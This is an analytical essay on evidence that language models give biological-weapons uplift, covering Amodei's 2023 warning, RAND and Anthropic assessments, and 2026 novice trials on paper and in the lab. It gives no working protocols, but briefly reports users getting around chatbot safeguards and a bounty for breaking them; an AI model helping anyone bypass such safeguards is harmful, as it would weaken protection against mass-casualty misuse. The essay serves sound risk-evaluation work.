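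The low expert average therefore supports two opposite conclusions. If specialists can do virology while getting almost four out of five questions wrong, then the work does not depend on answering such questions, and a model's high score is weak evidence that a novice could do it with the model's help. But specialists can rely on training, colleagues and repeated attempts when they get stuck. A novice has none of these, so advice of this quality could help a novice more than it would help the people who took the test. Only a trial with novices can show which effect is larger. AI Frontiers goes beyond this evidence when it claims that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because it equates access to expert advice with expert skill.

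Scores on the test also stopped tracking Anthropic's level of concern. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, about the same as Mythos Preview two months earlier. Anthropic's warnings became markedly stronger over those two months, so it must have based them on something else.

### New claims without a comparison group

The largest apparent change of position is between two RAND publications with different authors. The first reported a null result in 2024. The second, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues that language models already increase the risk. Brent and McKelvey first made this argument in June, and RAND published its edition on December 31. RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect the views of its clients and sponsors.

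Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1, ChatGPT-4o and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a laboratory procedure for producing a virus, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. This is a bolder claim than Anthropic made about its own models. As late as September 2025, the company applied its strongest biological safeguards only to the Opus 4 family, because those were the only models for which it could not rule out meaningful help to attackers.

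They relied on experts probing the models and had no internet-only group for comparison. To argue that written instructions can be enough, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemistry and built a bomb. The case shows that an amateur can do such work, but not how often amateurs succeed, because people who try and fail rarely become case studies. It is also an imperfect guide to biological weapons, since chemicals, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive.

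RAND's 2025 paper does not contradict its 2024 study, which tested older models. But the 2025 paper draws a stronger conclusion from a weaker comparison, so the two results can't be read as an increase on the same measure.

In April 2026, SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarised a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts said that several widely available chatbots had told them how someone might obtain genetic material, modify a pathogen and release it. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the 2023 classroom study, described answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Here too, the summary mentions no comparison with people who had only a search engine.

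Relman's remark does suggest that a chatbot can volunteer a step the user has overlooked, which a search engine can't easily do. That would be good evidence of uplift if novices could tell sound suggestions from bad ones, but the transcripts don't show whether anyone besides Relman can. Some of the answers also appeared only after users had got around the safeguards, and experts still told the newspaper that an attack would take considerable expertise.

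Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Critics had said much the same about the 2023 warnings. Anthropic's press statement appears to conflict with a policy essay its chief executive had published three months earlier, which said models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's chance of success. The two are compatible if he meant models without safeguards and the company meant the versions it sells, but Anthropic should explain why its assessments of the same kind of answer differ.

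### Amodei's reply to the sceptics

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some of the least sensible people dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was inevitable. By 2025, he writes, politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its dangers, even though the real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. His account of the dispute leaves out his own part in it. He had dropped the condition about guardrails in his spoken remarks to the Senate.

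He says the sceptics keep retreating. They first said that everything was on Google. He answers that this was never true, because some important steps and much practical know-how are not there, and that by the end of 2023 language models were "clearly providing information beyond what Google could give" for some steps. The published evidence from that period does not show this clearly. OpenAI's results for biologists pointed that way but were inconclusive.

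According to Amodei, sceptics then switched to arguing that models could not help with the whole process of acquiring a weapon. This objection was not new, though some people may have switched to it. Ouagrham-Gormley had argued in 2012 that information was not enough, and LeCun had raised the problem of laboratory work by November 2023. Amodei answers that models will soon guide an ordinary person through a complicated process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. That is a forecast about laboratory performance, but his evidence comes mostly from written tests.

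Amodei also responds to the objection that society can block attacks in other ways, such as by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. He supports such a requirement but points out that no federal law imposes one, and he sees it as an addition to safeguards on models.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that people who could use a model to cause mass death may not want to. Biological weapons may infect the attacker, they are hard to aim at particular victims, and a project that takes months may demand more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei replies that motives can change and that some terrorists are very patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he sees a serious risk over a few years and millions of users, though he gives no probability, as in 2023.

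Amodei's larger argument is that people with the ability to cause an epidemic have so far tended to lack the motive, and vice versa. Someone with the ability probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill. A sufficiently good AI model would give that person the skill. Righetti's risk model assumes nearly the opposite, that trained biologists are the most likely to attempt an attack, so in that model the risk grows more slowly than the number of people able to carry one out. If Amodei is right, the risk could grow faster than that number.

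Amodei more modestly claims that current models, without safeguards, are probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process of building a biological weapon. In 2023 he referred to "many more actors" without saying what training they would need.

### From beginners to well-resourced groups

The expected beneficiary changed again in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two are versions of the same model. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners.

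By then Anthropic was using two thresholds. The first, for known weapons, still concerned people with a basic technical background. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached this threshold, but treated the model as if it had. The second, for new kinds of weapons, concerned groups with money and expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this one, but much less clearly than earlier models had.

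Anthropic changed the second threshold between April and June. In April, a model met it if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The company admitted that, read very literally, this definition already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model had to be able to stand in for the scarce specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons.

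The revision had a good reason, since a threshold that any useful research tool would cross is not much use. But it also made it harder for Anthropic to declare a danger in this case. The company believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new weapons and materially increase their chances of success. That sounds very much like significant help, so the model might well have crossed the threshold under the April wording. A critic who suspects developers of exaggerating their products' powers would have expected the revision to make declaring a danger easier.

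The strongest evidence for the June warning came from an exercise on a harmless task, designing a defence against a crop disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert on language models and had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all three specialist teams, which Anthropic takes to suggest that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

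With only six teams, this result is weak evidence that specialist knowledge made no difference. If it made none, non-specialists would take the top two places 20% of the time, but they could also do so by luck if specialists kept a moderate advantage. No team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The figure for time saved is the graders' estimate.

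Anthropic also had five teams of three develop scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic reported no internet-only group for this trial, although its chemical trial compared three chemists who had only the internet with seven who had the model. The company therefore made its firmest claim about biology with a weaker comparison than it had used for Mythos Preview.

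It gave other reasons for caution. Mythos 5 rarely produced original ideas, tended to overcomplicate designs, and sometimes carried out a plan after spotting a flaw in it. Nobody could check whether its biological designs would work, because that would have meant building them.

Anthropic's language became firmer over the summer. Its June launch announcement said that models of this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", a much stronger claim than that uplift could not be ruled out. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, whereas before it had only treated a model as having passed that threshold. It held, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, as past the first threshold and short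 of the second.

The table lists the statements that indicate whom a model would help.

| Date | Source | Whom the model would help | How firm the claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Soice and colleagues | Students without scientific training | Chatbots already can |
| July 2023 | Amodei | "Many more actors" | Substantial risk within two to three years |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4 | People with a basic science education | Cannot rule it out |
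| June 2025 | Brent and McKelvey | Motivated users | Models of 2024 already can |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Science or engineering graduates without a biology degree | Models are probably approaching this point |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, on Mythos 5 | Well-resourced groups | The model can, without safeguards |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.1 | People with a basic technical background | The model can, for known weapons |

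Anthropic kept its claim about people with basic training, made it firmer, and added a claim about well-resourced groups. Complete beginners, like those in the 2023 classroom exercise, dropped out of the warnings. This looks like honest updating, because ever since OpenAI's 2024 study, in which biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, the evidence had pointed towards people with more training.

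The claim about well-resourced groups is harder to refute. Researchers can test science graduates in a trial, but not a state weapons programme, and they can't ask volunteers to invent a new weapon. It is also unclear whether "well-resourced" means a rich cult or a government. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, recommends that Anthropic develop new tests for this threshold with third parties, run larger human trials and have independent experts assess the risk. Those steps would at least allow people outside the company to reach a different conclusion.

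Safeguards on a public chatbot also offer less protection against these groups. Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. The requests came from abroad, apparently from state laboratories, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised a New York Times analysis. Unlike the earlier evidence, this bears on whether anybody wants such help, which Amodei had named as the weakest point in his argument. It doesn't show how much the models would have added to what a state laboratory already knows. A laboratory that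 studies pathogens for defence may also ask many of the same questions as one that wants to use them as weapons, and outsiders can't tell from the number of blocked requests which kind of laboratory sent them.

In the same report, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, praised Anthropic for watching for dangerous requests, if its account was accurate. He called the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, but expected that to change as developers improved models designed for biological research. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought a chatbot could already give a malicious user much more help than a web search could, because the user can keep asking new questions until they solve a problem.

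## Novice trials published in 2026, on paper and in the laboratory

In February 2026, two research teams published studies of how much the leading models of mid-2025 helped novices. One team set written questions and computer tasks, and people with models did far better than people with only the internet. The other ran an eight-week wet-lab study, in which hardly anyone, with or without models, finished the main tasks. Both teams used largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results must come from the tasks, the participants, the study designs or luck.

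### Questions and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* comes from researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test. The paper's main result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%.

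Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without models, which reduces the risk that one group had abler people. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer computer tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while virologists without models had scored 22%. On a similar test about working with human pathogens, the corresponding figures were 10%, 41% and 31%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the fourth, a test of basic molecular biology, the experts scored 33% and the novices with models scored 25%.

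These comparisons are unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had up to 90. The experts would presumably have done better with another hour.

It is also unclear how much the novices contributed to their own scores. About 80% of those with models got direct answers to key questions from them, and the best model working alone usually outscored the novices using models. On the molecular biology test, it scored 49%, nearly twice their score. On most of these tests, novices would have done best by copying that model's answers. Much of the measured uplift is therefore the models' own ability, minus whatever novices lost by doubting correct answers or choosing wrong ones.

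The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers suggest that people and models work well together on more open questions. The novices' score may also have been higher because a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for it early.

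Ten people supplied almost 400 answers to the written questions, so the results depend heavily on those ten. Most of them were in-person staff paid by the hour. Some participants in the study had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them, so the average biology novice might have got less out of the models.

The longest task, a virology design problem that took up to 13 hours, was the only one of the eight task sets on which models did not help. People with only the internet scored 58%, and people with models scored 53%. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect this removed most of the benefit a model could have provided. If so, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding the right information, which would fit the sceptics' view that models mostly replace a search engine. But only about 15 people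 attempted the task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence for any conclusion.

The paper's finding on safeguards is weak evidence of how the chatbots in the trial would respond to somebody who openly wanted a weapon. The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and concludes that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. But the participants were asking exam-style questions, many of which a chatbot could reasonably answer for a student.

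### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people for its trial and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use models as well. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They fairly closely match the people with a basic technical background described in Anthropic's capability threshold.

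Participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours, without a teacher or written instructions. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code. Active Site announced in advance that its main measure would be how many people completed all three. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a model. Marcus had wanted something close to this from OpenAI.

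Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The results for each task were as follows:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
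| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference on that task was significant: 80% of those with models succeeded, against 63% of those without (p = 0.025). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* does not correct for having tested four tasks besides the main outcome. With the correction that OpenAI used, the cut-off would be 0.0125, and neither result would be significant. But people with models also finished the task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, so the models probably helped with growing cells.

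More than half of the novices without models managed the task with no mentor. This counts against the usual argument about tacit knowledge, in which judging by eye whether cells are healthy is the standard example of a skill that people learn from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Video may convey this kind of skill better than text does, and a would-be attacker could watch videos before chatbots existed.

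The people with models also got further into the tasks they failed to finish. The trial's paper divides the work into 22 steps and reports that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, while Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17. Both counts look more impressive than they are, because somebody who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so a small early lead can show up again at every later step.

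After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after the fact, but it uses far more of the data.

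The same statistical model estimates a gain of only about 1.3-fold for the whole core sequence. Small gains on each step are worrying because they could compound, and three separate gains of 1.4-fold would multiply to almost threefold. One likely reason the estimate is lower is that the tasks were not independent. If success in assembling DNA had been unrelated to success in producing the virus, about two people in each group would have done both. Five did so without models and four with them, so the same capable people tended to succeed at both tasks.

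Participants' reasoning ability seems to have mattered about as much as having a model. At the end of the trial, 127 participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success in growing cells, and having a model was associated with about 1.8 times the odds.

### What the null result can exclude

Active Site sized its trial by assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40% with them. The actual rate without models was 6.6%, about a third of what it had assumed, and successes that rare reduce a study's statistical power. With about 76 people per group, the success rate with models would have had to reach roughly 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

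Smaller effects would often have gone unnoticed. The researchers calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher. At the upper end, about 13.5% of people with models would succeed, roughly twice the rate without them. The interval excludes both the 22-point increase that Active Site had planned for and the 15-point increase that experts had forecast on average.

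The result should also lower confidence in more moderate effects. Someone who had thought models equally likely to double the success rate or leave it unchanged should now lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 29%, judging only by how the nine successes were divided between the groups. The same calculation gives about 13% for a tripling. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than any 2024 study provided. But two more successes among the people with models would have put that group ahead, so the trial can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

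Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote about it for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial found no effect close to the elevenfold one that his own risk model had assumed for science and engineering graduates, although its participants were mostly undergraduates who worked for only eight weeks.

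The earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory involved only ten people. If they had been split into two groups of five and nobody in the internet-only group had succeeded, at least four of the five people using a model would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. A study that small can show researchers what goes wrong in running such an experiment, but it can rule out very little.

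Even a precise null result from Active Site would still have left much uncertain about real attacks. The trial supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. The harmless virus was easier to make than some viruses that worry specialists. These choices probably made success more common than it would be in a real attempt. Other rules had the opposite effect, since participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after the eight weeks.

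The time limit may have hidden some of the benefit. Half of the people with models had grown cells by day 31, whereas the internet-only group took until day 45 to reach the same point. Participants had to grow cells before they could start producing the virus, so many in the internet-only group had less than two weeks left for it. In a longer trial, the head start might have led to more completed sequences in the model group, or the internet-only group might have caught up.

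### Why uplift on paper did not carry over

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two studies. At the low end of the confidence interval for the written and computer tasks, models raise accuracy from 5% to about 12%, or roughly 2.4 times. The high end of the range for a typical laboratory task is 2.62 times, so the two ranges barely overlap.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biologist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking what any AI safety test measured and what claims that supports. Scale AI and SecureBio measured whether people submitted correct answers. The results support the claim that novices with models can get expert-level information, at least on the topics tested. They do not support the Scale AI and SecureBio paper's statement that people with limited experience can now perform tasks that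 once took years of training, because nobody in the study had to make an experiment work.

Active Site's laboratory trial measured what science students achieved with mid-2025 models in 156 hours. People who cite it as proof that chatbots cannot help with laboratory work also overstate its findings.

The trial's records suggest several reasons why the chatbots' help did not always carry over to laboratory work. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. As a result, participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have noticed the errors, but a novice has little knowledge to check the advice against.

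Some participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. This figure excludes pictures sent to Claude, so the true share may be lower. But participants who used the models more or uploaded more pictures did not do significantly better at growing cells. During the trial, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

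### The re-analysis of the DNA task

Assembling DNA was the only task on which the people with models did slightly worse. It began with a step that required no laboratory skill, in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a method for joining them. According to the trial's original coding, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them chose correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to complete the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

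Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many people who had supposedly chosen correctly had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 people therefore began the hands-on work with a design that could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for that part could be "as high as 41%".

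By this count, 31 people failed because of the design and 17 failed despite having a workable one. This weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main obstacle in the DNA task. Skill remains part of the explanation, though, because more than half of the people with a workable design still failed.

The 41% probably overestimates how often the others would have succeeded with a good design. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those people would have failed at the bench anyway. People who work out a correct design are probably also better than average at laboratory work. Because the re-analysis looks at each person's last attempt, somebody who started with a workable design, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong design would count as a design failure. The group is also small, with 12 successes out of 29, so the 95% confidence interval for the success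 rate runs from about 26% to 59%.

The 41% describes only the people who had models, so it does not measure uplift either. A fair comparison would need the same breakdown for the internet-only group, in which 14 of 76 people completed the task.

According to the re-analysis, bad advice caused much of the design failure. It reports that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and handled badly worded questions much less well. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but nobody ran a new trial. A better answer to a question from an old transcript does not show that a novice would have trusted, understood and followed it. With better advice, the participants would also have asked different follow-up questions.

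SecureBio has a public position in this dispute. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay it published nine days before the re-analysis appeared, argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Mak also co-wrote the re-analysis. RAND had published Brent and McKelvey's warning that existing models increase the risk. One re-analyst had helped Active Site run the trial, and another had commented on its paper.

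These connections are a good reason to have someone else check the coding of the notebooks. They matter more for the prediction about future trials than for the basic count of what people wrote that they had used.

Even if the prediction is right, repeating the trial might not confirm it. If a 2026 model had led all 60 people to a workable design and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the DNA task, or 32% instead of 16%. Four of the 12 who actually completed it also finished the other core tasks. At that rate, about eight of the 77 would have finished the whole core sequence, or 11%, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

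A trial of the same size would have at most about a 25% chance of finding that difference significant, and an 80% chance would require more than 500 people per group. For the DNA task alone, the chance would be about 60%. Unless the design changes, the next trial could produce another null result on its main measure even if models had become considerably more useful. Researchers could avoid this by allowing more time, choosing easier tasks or announcing in advance that they will judge the model by success on individual tasks.

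### Three explanations

Olvera says in *Tacit Knowledge* that hands-on skill is the real barrier. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone with years of experience, and expects AI to add little to this part of the work for now. For example, she says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts at measuring liquids.

The trial partly supports her argument. Without a teacher, 78% of the internet-only group passed the liquid-measuring task, typically after about eight attempts, and most of the group learned to grow cells. But only 12% produced the virus, and the DNA results show that many people fail in the laboratory even with a workable design. Novices can evidently learn some of these skills alone in a few weeks, but other skills may well take much longer.

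Jia and colleagues reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their judgement is informed by about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but people with long experience may forget how hard the basics once were. The trial's low completion rates suggest that most beginners still cannot complete a full sequence of fairly basic tasks within eight weeks.

Rodriguez and colleagues think the models of mid-2025 were too weak. The errors in the transcripts are direct evidence for this in the DNA task. There is less evidence for it in the virus production task, where success was about as rare and the model group did somewhat better, though not significantly. Righetti raises a related possibility, that the models were good enough but the participants had not yet learned to use them well. The written and computer tasks also suggest this, since models working alone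 usually beat the people using them.

Novices may also have been the wrong people to test. The trial's paper notes that trained researchers can ask precise questions and recognise bad advice, so a model may help them more. Righetti, writing for METR, points out that the trial addressed only one kind of threat and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though he does not call novices the wrong group. OpenAI's study, in which biologists gained more than students, fits the idea that novices were the wrong group, as does Anthropic's growing concern about well-resourced groups. In Active Site's trial, participants with more biology experience did not benefit more from models, but all of them had so little experience that the result is almost no evidence about experts.

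These explanations can all be partly true, and a single trial could help separate them. It would need an internet-only group, a group with a mid-2025 model and a group with a 2026 model, each with both novices and people with laboratory training. The researchers would record separately whether each participant had a workable design and whether the bench work succeeded.

If hands-on skill is the barrier, the newer model should help novices produce more workable designs but lead to few additional successes in the laboratory. If the old models were too weak, novices using the 2026 model should complete clearly more tasks than novices using the older one. If novices are the wrong group to test, trained people should gain more than novices from the same model.

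Such a trial would be large, but money is probably not the main difficulty. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, one of the question benchmarks in the Scale AI study. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants another model costs little, although comparing models reliably would take more participants. By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

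## How accurate the warnings were and whether they lost credibility

Whether the 2023 warnings were accurate is a separate question from whether the people who gave them kept the public's trust. Accuracy is easier to judge, because Amodei's forecast to the Senate was about the systems of July 2025 to July 2026, and that period is over. Hardly anybody has tried to measure trust.

### Scoring Amodei's forecast

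The table scores each part of the forecast separately. "Unmet" means that the published evidence counts against a claim but does not disprove it.

| Part of the forecast | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2023 filled in some specialist steps, "incompletely and unreliably" | Met | The 2024 studies found small or uncertain effects |
| Later models would know much more of what specialists know | Met | Models outscored most virologists from April 2025 |
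| They would fill in "all the missing pieces" | Unmet | Every plan and protocol in Anthropic's biology trials of spring 2026 had a critical flaw |
| Many more people would become able to carry out an attack | Unmet for novices with mid-2025 models, untested for later models | Novices rarely completed the core laboratory tasks, with or without models |
| The risk of this outcome was "substantial" | Untestable | Amodei gave no probability |
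| Nobody would add appropriate guardrails (a condition) | Did not hold for the leading American chatbots | Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards in 2025 |

Amodei's warning was most accurate about models' knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, three months before the start of the period he had forecast.

"All the missing pieces" was a much higher standard. In April and June 2026, near the end of the forecast window, Anthropic ran trials using models without safeguards, and these still produced no complete plan. In September, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A generous reader might therefore call the forecast slightly early, although the judgement isn't independent confirmation, because Amodei runs Anthropic, and a model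 can help a good deal without supplying every step.

The evidence on who could carry out an attack comes from Active Site's trial, which used models from the start of the period. The trial doesn't show what novices could do with the models available by the end.

Developers largely acted on the warning. The Hindustan Times reports that the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, but an update in August 2026 cut these errors by about 85%. OpenAI runs a $50,000 bounty programme for vetted applicants who try to break its biological safeguards. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, however, judges that China has done a worse job of stopping its models from giving dangerous biological answers, and that its many open-source models make safeguards harder to enforce.

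Guardrails don't explain why the prediction about "all the missing pieces" was wrong, because Anthropic tested models without guardrails. The people who gave the warnings also can't take credit for preventing attacks unless somebody shows that the attacks would have happened without the guardrails.

Soice and colleagues' warning has held up less well than Amodei's. They treated any weakness in the chatbots as a secondary obstacle. Active Site's participants had much better models and a fully equipped laboratory, but about 95% of them failed to complete the core tasks.

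### What experts expected, and when

Amodei's timing looks better when compared with specialists' forecasts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey in which 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

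The institute then asked how this figure would change if models reached various levels of ability. The median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the earlier figure, if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. According to the institute, which worked with SecureBio on the comparison, o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the levels, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Most of the experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about a test in their own field, although they had seen over a year more of progress than Amodei had when he gave his estimate of two to three years in 2023.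 He never predicted a test score, which limits the credit he can claim. But most specialists would have agreed with anyone who dismissed his estimate as alarmist at the time, and on this measure the specialists were further off than he was.

A later survey suggests that the experts have not raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the same institute put a very similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after Active Site approached it in August 2025. The median was again 0.3%, even though o3's result was months old by then.

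The comparison is rough, since the second group was different and the question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Opinions in the second group also varied widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. Still, if people had applied the first survey's conditional forecast, the median should have risen. Perhaps participants in the first survey had imagined that a model able to match virologists would also be much better at everything else, and the real one seemed less impressive. Some in the second group may not have heard about the result. In either case, a conditional forecast may not predict what people will believe once the condition is met.

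In the first survey, the experts' estimates also depended heavily on guardrails. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, but at 0.4% if developers also had strong protections against misuse and the law required companies to screen synthetic DNA orders and customers. By their estimates, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A news report that dropped Amodei's condition about guardrails therefore left out measures that experts later judged would prevent most of the danger.

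### Why the absence of an attack settles little

No AI-assisted biological attack had caused an epidemic by the end of the period Amodei's warning covered, but that is very weak evidence about who was right.

Suppose someone is undecided about whether AI has raised the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it has, the chance of a year without such an epidemic is 98.5%. If it hasn't, the chance is 99.7%. After one quiet year, a 50% credence in the higher risk should fall to

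(0.5 × 0.985) / (0.5 × 0.985 + 0.5 × 0.997) ≈ 49.7%.

At that rate, the credence would fall to 20% after about 115 years without such an epidemic. Even at the higher risk, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is only about 14%.

Smaller or failed attacks would be more informative, since they should happen more often, but their absence also has several possible explanations. Transformer points out that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year and that attacks remain extremely rare, which suggests that few people with the skill want to use it. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, emphasises a lack of ability instead. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that many terrorists have wanted such weapons for 25 years but have not found them easy to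 get. Better chatbots could change a lot if lack of ability is the main reason attacks are rare, but would change little if the main reason is that few skilled people want to attack. A few years without attacks would fit either explanation.

Critics of the warnings also deserve only limited credit. In 2024 Lentzos and colleagues forecast that AI in its existing form was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons over the next few years. Nothing has contradicted that forecast so far, but contrary evidence probably wouldn't have appeared by now even if the forecast were wrong.

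### How the sceptics did

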